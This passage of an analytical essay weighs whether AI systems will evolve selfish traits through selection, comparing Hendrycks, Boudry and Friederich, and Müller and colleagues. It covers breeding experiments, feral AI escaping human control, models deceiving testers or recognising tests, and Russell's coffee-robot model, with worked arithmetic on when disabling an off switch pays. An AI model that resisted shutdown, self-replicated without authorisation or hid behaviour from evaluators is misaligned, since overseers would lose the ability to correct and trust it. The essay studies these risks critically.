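Their examples of ecosystems come from simpler digital worlds. More than thirty years ago, Tom Ray designed Tierra, a virtual environment in which self-replicating programs compete for memory and processor time. He set no goal for the programs. Parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying themselves and took what they needed from neighbours. Hosts evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Cooperative programs also emerged, and cheats then invaded them. In a later platform, Avida, each program has its own protected memory and earns rewards for performing logical tasks. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together in Avida, the conflict repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions.

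These experiments are good evidence that cheating and parasitism can arise without biology or intelligence. They are weaker evidence about today's AI, because the programs in Tierra could copy themselves from the start and ran in an environment built for copying. Avida is also a mixed case, since its experimenters choose which tasks earn rewards.

Müller and colleagues argue that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matched human abilities. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. People have similar weaknesses, such as an appetite for sugar, and current language models can already exploit the human wish for affection and attention. Evolving AI could also do harm without manipulating anyone, as cyanobacteria did when they released oxygen and made much of the early Earth uninhabitable for older organisms. AI systems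 and people use some of the same resources, so Müller and colleagues expect any efficient self-replicating system to divert resources vital to human survival sooner or later, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

### Inheriting what a system has learned or designed

The three authors expect AI to evolve faster than living things, partly because an AI system's successors can inherit what it learned in use. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, and it differs from ordinary biological inheritance, in which a blacksmith's children do not inherit his strong arms. Developers can save new learning in an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves, or merge the parameters of two models. AI systems can also gain new traits by design instead of random mutation. A language model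 might work out which functions it would need to survive and replicate, then find code that supplies them, much as a bacterium can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated strain. The authors also discuss systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites and tests its own code.

In the Price equation, learned and designed improvements belong to the transmission term. They may make AI change faster than any organism, but they reduce the share of the change that selection explains, and the learning or design sets their direction. For example, an agent that rewrites its own code to pass programming tests gets better at passing them. Predicting selfish traits from this kind of change requires an argument about what the learner or designer is aiming at, which Lewontin's conditions do not provide. Faithful inheritance still matters for selection itself, because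 it preserves any selfish trait that happens to succeed.

### Where the two accounts part

Hendrycks does not distinguish breeding from natural selection. He argues that when companies compete, people mostly choose to copy whatever keeps them competitive, so someone who breeds an AI to be more competitive is merely the means by which natural selection acts. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

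Müller and colleagues make a more modest claim about the present than Hendrycks does. He holds that the distinction between blind selection and breeding matters little in a competitive market, whereas they keep the distinction and describe AI as approaching blind selection. According to The Brighter Side of News, they accept that self-improving AI remains largely confined to test environments under human oversight, that people still maintain it, and that deployment policy still limits open-ended evolution. They also think that breeding is less likely than an ecosystem to end in catastrophe. When Boudry objected that they had overstated how close the danger was, they answered in July 2026 that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps". They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but added that this ability is not yet a product of evolution.

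However, they do not consider breeding safe. Farmers have selected animals for milk, meat and calm temperaments, which do not help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive its makers. Developers also have to judge a complex system by its outward behaviour, so they may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. On this argument, an undesirable trait could spread even if every developer disliked it, provided that the trait comes along with intelligence. Whether it does is an empirical question about AI systems that the history of cattle cannot settle.

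### How strong, and in favour of what

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that meet them, including languages, musical genres, legal systems and car designs. He says most of these are no danger to humanity because they are not agents, cannot exist without people, or do not compete much with us. That is sensible, but it means that the conditions alone don't distinguish AI from musical genres. In his account, AI is dangerous because of its agency, independence and competition with people, and each of these needs its own evidence.

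He recognises that the strength of selection matters, and writes that anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible for AI has to argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents and that there will be little competition. I think this misplaces the burden of proof, because selection can be fast and strong without acting on a particular trait. If a market discards nine AI agents out of ten every year for being inaccurate, and selfish agents are as common among the survivors as among the discarded, there is no selection on selfishness. The more exact conditions in his own appendix, which he takes from Godfrey-Smith, require the trait to covary with propagation and partly cause it.

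His weak requirement for heredity raises a similar problem. Any resemblance between generations meets it, but the better rule's final share among the thousand firms depended heavily on how many newcomers copied survivors, so "some retention" could result in a small share or a large one.

The direction of selection can also depend on small details, such as how often clients discover that an agent cuts corners. Suppose an honest agent keeps 90% of its clients each year. A second agent gets better results by cutting corners, so it keeps 95% of the clients who don't find out, but it loses all of those who do. If 2% find out each year, it keeps 93.1% of its clients and gains market share. If 10% find out, it keeps only 85.5% and loses market share. The two agents tie when about 5% find out. If they start with equal shares, and new clients replace the lost ones and divide between the agents in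 the same proportions as the remaining clients, the second agent will have about 58% of the market after ten years at the 2% rate and about 37% at the 10% rate.

Competition is equally intense in both cases, but people notice more often in one than in the other. Hendrycks could plausibly reply that more capable agents will be better at avoiding notice, and that firms under pressure will spend less on monitoring. But these are claims about detection and budgets, and they can be investigated directly without appealing to natural selection. Boudry objects in Quillette that selection does not by itself imply selfishness. Whether it produces selfishness depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

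Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but complain that regulators cannot use it without measurable thresholds. They propose that assessors examine five properties of an AI system together with the tools and software around it:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, code or other modifications persist and pass on
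- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models
- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, market performance or success at evading controls
- what access it has to the outside world

They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, which would help establish which agents descend from which. Their proposal is more useful than a yes-or-no judgment on whether Lewontin's conditions hold, because a system could score high on one property and low on another. But it still mostly assesses whether a source of selection exists. To estimate how strong the selection is, an assessor would need to compare how far variants with and without a given trait spread over some period, and lineage records would be a natural source of data for this.

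Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, would be difficult to assess. Thousands of people may alter one model, and popular versions become the basis for further versions. Each person chooses deliberately, but nobody controls the whole population of models. Müller and colleagues cite this decentralised activity as a reason to think an ecosystem scenario is plausible. Boudry and Friederich think designers still mostly control AI evolution.

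## The view that AI systems are bred, not naturally selected

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems vary, that some spread more than others and that new systems resemble old ones, but they deny that selfish AI follows. Poodles and wolves both meet Lewontin's conditions, but owners decide when and with whom poodles breed, and only wolves live under the kind of selection that tends to produce animals dangerous to people. On this view AI systems are like poodles, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw, and can favour those that are helpful and obedient.

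The argument appeared as a preprint in 2024 and later in *Philosophical Studies*. It could fail in two ways. People might lose control over which AI systems get copied, or they might keep control but copy the wrong ones because the results they reward differ from the traits they want.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations can meet them to very different degrees. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* places populations in what he calls a Darwinian space. Its dimensions measure how closely a population resembles a textbook case of evolution by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich name four of them:

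- Fidelity of copying, which has to be high enough to preserve gains but not so high that no new variants arise.
- Reproductive specialisation. In animals only eggs and sperm pass anything on, and the rest of the body dies.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape a small change to an organism makes a small difference to its success, so selection can improve it step by step. On a rugged one a small change can be ruinous.
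- How far success depends on an individual's own features. Borel's coin-tossers, who kept playing through luck alone, would score zero.

Most computer viruses are a marginal case of natural selection, because they copy themselves without mutating. AI development also looks marginal, or at least hard to classify. Hendrycks does not say whether new variants will come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. A company can copy a model's parameters exactly, so nearly all the variation must come from retraining and redesign, which can change a great deal at once. AI developers also borrow freely from rivals, whereas an animal inherits only from its parents. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent mix in this way.

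The point about borrowing is weaker than the rest. Bacteria swap genes across lineages, as the two philosophers acknowledge, and still evolve resistance to antibiotics quickly. Borrowing makes descent harder to trace, but it can also help traits spread, including bad ones.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on a further dimension, how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers direct variation because they have some idea of what a change will do before they try it, as when aircraft designers apply aerodynamics. They also direct selection, which matters more because whoever chooses among the variants decides which traits spread, even if every variant arises at random.

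Godfrey-Smith thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology, and Hendrycks relies on the same judgement in an appendix. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction is irrelevant to whether selection is taking place, but they think it is essential for predicting what selection will produce.

### Who controls reproduction

Their criterion for domestication is control of reproduction. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, a study of Darwin's work, acclimatisation societies defined domestication as reproduction under human control by the second half of the nineteenth century, and many modern definitions still do. By this criterion, domestication comes in degrees. House cats are at best partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. An animal population goes feral when it escapes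 and regains control of its own breeding.

By this test, today's AI is domesticated, because people decide what to launch, change or abandon. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and making slightly varied copies of itself. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the better ones, but people still make the decisions about launching, changing or abandoning systems. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to remove systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, which would put those traits at a disadvantage.

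They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI undergoes natural selection, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding. To show that natural selection produces selfishness, he uses evidence from the wild, where no one chooses which animals reproduce. His conclusion follows only if both steps involve the same kind of selection. Selection in the minimal sense doesn't always favor selfishness, since owners have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which has made many breeds meek.

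The word "selfish" also changes meaning. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into copying them by growing floppy ears. This metaphor is harmless, but it does not make the dog selfish, and it adds nothing to the explanation that people like floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich would call an AI system selfish in the ordinary sense only if it unconditionally aimed to continue existing, and perhaps to reproduce. Hendrycks's technical sense, in which behaviour is selfish if it spreads the agent's information at others' expense, is much easier to satisfy and correspondingly less alarming.

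The objection that AI systems are bred, not naturally selected, succeeds against the short version of Hendrycks's argument. It doesn't settle his longer one, in which competition limits which traits developers can select for. In that argument, the traits selected depend on what wins customers, and the objection doesn't show which traits those are.

Boudry and Friederich do not claim that breeding makes AI safe. An army might select the systems best at killing, and those systems would still count as domesticated because people controlled their reproduction. The American Bully XL is a domesticated dog that can endanger even its owner. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about feral AI. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selfish and dominant systems could be expected to emerge. Their extreme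 case comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds their successors.

However, they doubt that losing human control would necessarily bring back blind selection. Capable AI systems might plan their own evolution, and it is hard to see why a superintelligence would rely on clumsy trial and error. But the argument for expecting docile systems would no longer hold, because it assumed that the selectors want docility, and AI systems choosing their own successors might not.

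### Aircraft, reactors and cigarettes

Boudry and Friederich use older technologies to show that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Better engineering and regulation contributed, but so did passengers, who avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

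Critics of nuclear power once predicted that rival suppliers would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Nuclear power instead became one of the safest energy sources by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste. Some analysts now think its safety rules are excessive.

The comparison holds only if strict regulation, liability law and consumers' wish for safety supply the selection pressure. Aviation meets this condition unusually well because crashes are visible and kill the airline's own customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. The nuclear case is better evidence for regulation than for markets, since households cannot choose their electricity by reactor design.

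Boudry's later essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) contains an example that points the other way. Boudry mentions that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. These companies were also competing for customers, but customers bought cigarettes for their immediate effect, and the damage appeared decades later.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two differences between AI and the safer technologies. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known ways for a reactor to fail, such as loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI could cause harm in too many ways to list in advance. Engineers also understand reactors far better than the inner workings of large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich accept that both differences make AI harder to regulate, but they see neither as a reason for selfish traits to spread. A product with many uses undergoes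 many tests, and people choose the selection pressure that each test applies.

### The exchange of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar line between breeding and open ecosystems in April 2026, but they thought the analogy with livestock too reassuring. Boudry answered in his essay, and then in a shorter letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The authors replied on 2 July, and he responded to that reply in *What Does AI Want?*

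Their main objection is that breeding cows for milk leaves the farmer in control, whereas breeding AI systems for intelligence may not. Boudry replies that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a desire for dominance. Someone has to program that desire, or it has to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

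The chess example shows that great skill can exist without ambition. But it is a poor test of the objection, because a chess program that gets better at chess learns nothing that would help it mislead its developers or get around a restriction on its network access. The objection concerns general abilities that do help with such things. The objection also doesn't require a desire for dominance, since a system that pursues an assigned task by finding loopholes becomes harder to control as it gets better at finding them. Boudry's list of routes to dangerous motives is also too short, since his paper with Friederich mentions fighting dogs, which people bred to be vicious.

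Another objection is that the analogy assumes one breeder, while open-weight models have many. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that husbandry has normally worked this way, since medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people with no central programme. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so a single selfish type is less likely to take over everywhere.

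This is a good reply to the prediction that all AI systems will converge on selfishness, but it helps less if one bad lineage is enough to do serious damage. Suppose 1,000 groups each modify a model in their own way, and each has a 0.5% chance of producing a version that is dangerous and hard to withdraw. The chance that none of them does is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The figures are invented, but they show how diversity can keep most systems safe while making a dangerous exception almost certain.

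The appeal to medieval breeders also weakens Boudry's argument. He says himself that many of their decisions were unconscious, and Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich cite, treated unconscious selection as a stage between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People who keep their best animals and eat the rest may change a breed without intending to. They control reproduction but don't plan the resulting traits. The case for optimism about AI rested on "fore-sighted and intelligent agents" choosing desirable traits, but humans can control copying without exercising that foresight.

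Müller and colleagues also expect selection to continue after release. A developer may favour docile systems, but a platform may then favour whichever version holds users' attention, and a criminal may favour whichever is best at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this and classes it as breeding by people with bad aims, so he blames them rather than evolution. He is right about the cause, but this means that AI systems can acquire harmful traits over generations while remaining fully domesticated.

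### Breeding by behaviour alone

In July Müller and colleagues stood by their point that the evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", or based on outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 trials has only about a 10% chance of showing the fault, but ten million uses after release would produce about a hundred such failures. Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse.

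Boudry concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk", but replies that it was true of all domestication until recently. For thousands of years people bred dogs by looks and temperament without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already suggested in their paper that opaque AI could return engineering to that earlier condition, in which people relied on trial and error instead of understanding. As an example of how such breeding goes wrong, they cited potato growers, who have repeatedly produced poisonous varieties when their crosses reactivated a dormant gene.

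The precedent of domestication shows that people can domesticate what they do not understand, but not that they can remove a trait they never observe. If two AI systems behave identically in every test and differ only in rare situations outside the tests, developers are equally likely to copy either one, so the covariance between the hidden difference and copying in the Price equation is zero. Breeding therefore makes the hidden trait neither more nor less common, and how often it appears depends on training and design.

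A system might also behave well because it recognises a test. Boudry and Friederich find the argument from this possibility close to circular, since a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They add that a truly Darwinian version would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing. This is a fair criticism of the claim that selection creates selfishness, but a system can behave differently when tested without being selfish. Volkswagen's emissions software, which Hendrycks discusses, did so even though it had no interests of its own.

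Researchers also disagree about whether current models really deceive anyone. Müller and colleagues wrote in April that AI systems already show deceptive skill and have hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry noted that they gave no reference, and attributed such behaviour largely to language models continuing the kind of story a prompt suggests. He added that deception seems to reduce a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain against it. That argument holds only for deception the laboratories detect. Müller and colleagues' warning about imperfect control applies to the rest, because control that catches only some deceptive models favours those it misses, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

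### How close is feral AI?

The two sides disagree less about the present than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both think blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They differ over how near that situation is. The April paper presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites and tests its own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that which versions produce offspring depends mainly on their scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming problems that people chose. If selection counts as breeding when people set the standard, he is right that this is still breeding.

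The authors had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. In July the authors agreed about the virus's history but said their point had been that people knew the routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have restricted them.

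They also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry thinks the principle ignores the benefits lost through caution, and cites the resistance to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He accepts that a narrower rule against catastrophe might be justified. A ban on self-replicating agents would give up few benefits, which may be why the two sides can agree on it despite disagreeing about the principle.

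Unlike many sceptics, Boudry finds it plausible that somebody will eventually release feral AI, by accident or on purpose, and that people would struggle to eliminate it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. In a footnote, he acknowledges as an exception that early humans drove several species of large animal to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people.

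A reader of the essay supported his view by pointing out that feral dogs are not wolves. They still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherited the traits that earlier breeders selected. AI systems that escaped would likewise start with whatever habits their developers had given them. It is less clear how long those habits would last, since selection after the escape would favour them only if they helped the systems spread.

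### Foxes selected for tameness

The best-known attempt to breed docility began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started selecting farmed silver foxes in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication*, a 1999 article in *American Scientist*. Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, from when a pup was one month old until it was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team let no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that tameness would reflect inheritance rather than handling.

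In the sixth generation, the experimenters had to add a new top class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. This class made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations, when Trut was writing.

Boudry and Friederich find this encouraging, because a breeder who tests directly for docility, and rejects nearly every animal that lacks it, can produce it within a human lifetime. But Belyaev's conditions were favourable. The test measured almost exactly the trait the breeders wanted, and a month-old fox could not know what the test was for. Belyaev could also accept losses in every other trait. If docility and ability vary independently, a developer who wants a model in the top 5% on both can expect to find one in every 400 candidates. With only a hundred candidates, the developer will usually have to compromise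 on one of them.

Trut also reported floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur, which neither she nor Belyaev had selected for. The experiment became the standard evidence that selecting for tameness brings a set of other traits with it. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed that reading in 2020, in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them since the late nineteenth century, and argued that supposedly new traits had existed before the experiment.

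If they are right, the foxes were not wild animals when Belyaev began, and their history is weaker evidence of how quickly wild animals become tame. Selection still made the foxes friendlier, but the claim that a package of linked traits came with friendliness becomes much more doubtful. The foxes are therefore poor support for any general claim that breeding for one quality also produces others. Whether breeding AI for intelligence also produces deceit has to be studied in AI systems.

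### Hens and quail selected by different standards

Experiments with poultry show why it matters what a breeder's test leaves out. Hens that share a cage sometimes peck one another to death. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began selecting White Leghorn hens for life in such cages. He housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. According to a review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, each cage held nine birds, and by the sixth generation the selected hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens living alone.

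The 1996 study compared hens bred from the best cages with unselected hens in single cages, although popular accounts often say the comparison was with hens bred from the best individual layers. The study therefore does not show how unselected hens would have fared in groups by the sixth generation, and some of the fall in deaths could have come from changes in care. Still, a drop that large in four generations is hard to explain by care alone.

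The reason that the standard matters is clearest in a simple model. Let $D$ be the effect of a hen's genes on her own output and $S$ their effect on the output of each cage mate. In a cage of $n$ hens, her total contribution is

$$T = D + (n-1)S$$

Suppose an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs than average because she drives others from the food, and each of her eight cage mates lays 5 fewer as a result. The cage as a whole lays 40 − 20 = 20 fewer eggs. A breeder who compares individual records will choose her, while one who compares cage totals will reject her. If the first breeder fills a cage with hens like her, each hen gains 20 eggs from her own aggression and loses 40 to the aggression of the others.

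*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a direct test of two selection standards in Japanese quail. The researchers bred two lines for weight at six weeks while restricting access to food. In one line they chose birds only by the direct effect of their genes on their own weight. In the other they also counted the effect on cage mates. Over 23 rounds of selection, the line chosen by both effects gained about half a gram per round. The line chosen only by direct effects gained nothing, and deaths in it rose by about a third of a bird per hatch each round. The margins of error were wide, roughly half the size of each effect, but a later experiment on the same quail confirmed the results.

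The researchers wanted heavier birds in both lines and controlled the breeding of both, but the line they selected on direct effects alone had more deaths and no extra weight. Selecting individuals can also fail outside poultry and without any aggression. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* cites work in which selecting whole groups changed the population size of flour beetles and the leaf area of a small plant, *Arabidopsis*, while selecting individuals changed neither.

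These results count against both sides of the dispute about AI. Hendrycks infers bad traits from competition, but Muir's families competed to be bred, and their birds became less deadly to one another. Boudry and Friederich infer acceptable traits from human control, but the quail breeders had complete control and applied a standard that defeated their purpose. If a company compares software agents by how many tasks each one finishes, an agent that crowds others off a shared server will finish more, and the company may copy it without wanting that habit. If the company measured the total output of all the agents on the server, it would prefer a different agent.

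Muir could change the standard for every bird because he owned them all, and the harm was easy to count. A developer can do the same for the models it keeps on its own computers, but it cannot change the standard for copies that other people have downloaded, or select against harm that its tests don't record.

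## The view that power does not require selection

A third reply to the objection is that a single AI system might gain power without selection among AI systems. It might work out that resources are useful, learn from feedback which of its habits work, or copy habits from people and institutions that selection has already shaped. If any one of these routes is enough, it matters much less whether anything removes unsuccessful AI systems.

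### Planning and the off switch

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known early version of the planning argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, but they are not inherited. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a system that reasons about its goal will develop these tendencies unless its designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

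On this account, even reproduction can be a step in a plan. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's organisation Self-Aware Systems, argues that a system could guard against destruction by copying itself and dispersing the copies, so that losing one matters less. Bacteria divide because they descend from cells that divided, but a planner of the kind Omohundro describes would copy itself as soon as it saw the advantage, even if it had no ancestors.

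In 2019, Russell expressed the argument as a small Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's choices move it between states and earn it rewards. The example appears in the exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The agent earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, and the agent has a button that disables the person. The best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. Russell put no hatred, ambition or survival instinct into the model, so the result is unaffected by Zador and LeCun's point in Scientific American that AI never evolved a survival instinct.

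Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. Let $p$ be the chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and $q$ the chance that tampering with the switch goes wrong and ends the errand. A robot that leaves the switch alone succeeds with probability $1-p$, and one that tampers succeeds with probability $1-q$, so tampering improves its chances only if $q < p$. In Russell's example, $q = 0$. If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 20%, the robot should leave the switch alone.

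LeCun added that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. But many useful tasks go on for a long time. Suppose the robot has to bring one cup a day for a year, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone switches it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver

$$\sum_{t=1}^{365} 0.99^{\,t} \approx 96$$

cups. If it disables the switch it delivers 365. Tampering now pays even when there is a 70% chance that it goes wrong and the robot delivers nothing. The length of the task has changed the answer, though the robot wants nothing except to deliver coffee.

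LeCun mainly replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that designers could correct the objective whenever bad effects appeared. In the one-cup case, a penalty for tampering worth a single cup is more than enough. In the one-year case the penalty would have to exceed 269 cups, so a designer who tuned it on short errands would have set it far too low for the one-year case. Russell himself pointed to LeCun's remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, which he took as proof that a competent company had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. LeCun thought it showed that people correct their mistakes.

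Russell also described corporations as machines that people built to maximise a fixed objective, profit. By his account, fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and planned a campaign that defeated everyone else in practice, though not in argument. LeCun regarded this as a problem for law and economics, not AI. Russell's account complicates the comparison with institutions. If he is right, some of the most powerful firms owe part of their position to foresight, so describing them as a bundle of unplanned habits is incomplete.

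A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, more often sided with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated, but criticized all the participants as confused about what follows from a fixed task environment. The toy model supports this criticism. Its result applies to an agent whose environment contains a switch and a button, and does not establish which real systems are in that position.

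*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) summarises the fear in terms of a computer that wants to win at chess and therefore threatens anything in its way, and rejects it. The chess programs that Boudry cites support that rejection. A chess engine plans very well, but it models only the board and can make only legal chess moves, so it cannot choose to buy more processors. To arrive at self-protection by reasoning, a planner needs a model that includes its own off switch and some action that affects the switch. Chess engines are therefore counterexamples to the claim that capable systems "of any design" will have these drives, but they provide little evidence about an agent that has read about off switches and can send email.

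LeCun also objected in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without reference to any objective. That objection is weaker now that agents work for hours towards a written goal. Boudry still distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and belong to a coherent self, from programmed goals, which are narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context. He's right that the word "goal" covers both. But the coffee robot's goal is of the second kind, and the argument applies to it as long as its task is long enough.

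### What learning can replace

A planner needs a good model of the world, but a learner can start with a poor one if it gets feedback. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, describes organisms, firms and some AI systems as two nested loops. The inner loop, such as a brain or a company's logistics software, learns a lot from little experience, but it optimizes stand-ins for success, such as the number of daily users, which can be wrong. The outer loop of death, bankruptcy or failure to reproduce gives very little information per case, but it depends on actual success, however flattering the internal reports are.

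The essay explains the slowness by describing a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions about premises, staff and advertising, but receive only one bit of information about all of them. If the company fails, nobody can tell whether the accountant or the choice of city caused the bankruptcy. The only general remedy is to run many companies and see which decisions are more common among the survivors. This is expensive and works only if successors copy those decisions reliably.

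Machine learning allows a direct comparison between selection and other methods. An evolutionary method has thousands of slightly different neural networks play a video game, then builds the next network using only their final scores, without identifying which moves were good. A simple learning method assigns credit a little more finely. In an example the essay takes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a program plays 100 games of Pong with 200 decisions in each and wins 12. It then makes all 2,400 decisions from the games it won more likely and the other 17,600 less likely. This discourages many good moves from lost games, yet methods of this family need only about a third to a tenth as much experience as evolutionary methods. PILCO, a program that first learns a model of its surroundings and then uses it to plan, can learn to balance a pole in about ten attempts. Standard methods may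 still struggle with this task after 10,000. However, PILCO needs so much computation that it can't handle problems much harder than balancing a pole.

A shopkeeper can learn from results far more easily than the business in the thought experiment. A shop that stocks 20 products for a year produces 7,300 daily sales figures, each tied to a price the shopkeeper chose. The shopkeeper can discover within a week that a price is too high, without any rival shop having to close. When results arrive quickly and the learner can trace them to their cause, learning achieves what culling would, and does so faster.

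Learning is much worse at detecting flaws in the measure of success it uses. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained agents to play capture-the-flag in teams. Each agent learned from points awarded during play, but an agent can collect points while its team loses. So the researchers added an outer loop over a population of 30 agents, which replaced those that did badly in matches with altered copies of better ones.

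Pain plays a similar role within one body, according to the essay, and it protects people partly because they can't turn it off. Doctors once tried to build gloves and socks that detected heat and pressure and warned patients who couldn't feel pain. The patients ignored the warnings. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

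These examples show that an outer check can work without anything dying. The check might be a bank balance that an agent can't edit or a supervisor it can't overrule. But an AI system that escaped its supervisors would also lose the checks that corrected its learning, and it could persist in a mistaken idea of success until the mistake ruined it. Learning without selection therefore explains quick gains better than lasting ones.

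### Habits copied from people

The selection might also have happened before any AI existed. Over centuries, people learned to haggle, keep accounts, form alliances, flatter officials and hide bad news. The methods that helped their users were more likely to last, and people wrote about them. A language model learns to predict this writing and can reproduce the habits in it, including habits of self-protection, even if no AI system has ever succeeded or failed because of them. In the Price equation, all of this would fall under transmission, but the habits would be partly the result of selection among the people who were imitated.

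Boudry's view that such imitation produces only the appearance of deception is relevant to what AI systems want, but it matters less to a supplier who cuts its price because an AI agent made up a cheaper competitor.

Text is an unreliable way to pass on habits, though. If all the travellers who left Chicago in Alchian's story had kept diaries, a library of them would contain nineteen accounts of a wrong road for every account of the right one. If only the successful travellers had published, the library would describe the right road along with every superstition those lucky travellers held. Writing also leaves out much of what skilled people do without noticing. A model trained on the whole library can learn to write like a successful trader well before it can trade successfully.

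### AI shopkeepers

Agents that run small businesses have had the chance to gain resources by all three routes. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each step was easy, but performance often got worse over long runs. The paper also warned that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources can be used for harm as well as good.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, then tested a model in a real shop with Andon Labs, the firm that developed the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, sold goods from a refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind instead of making the sale. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it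 had paid for them. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

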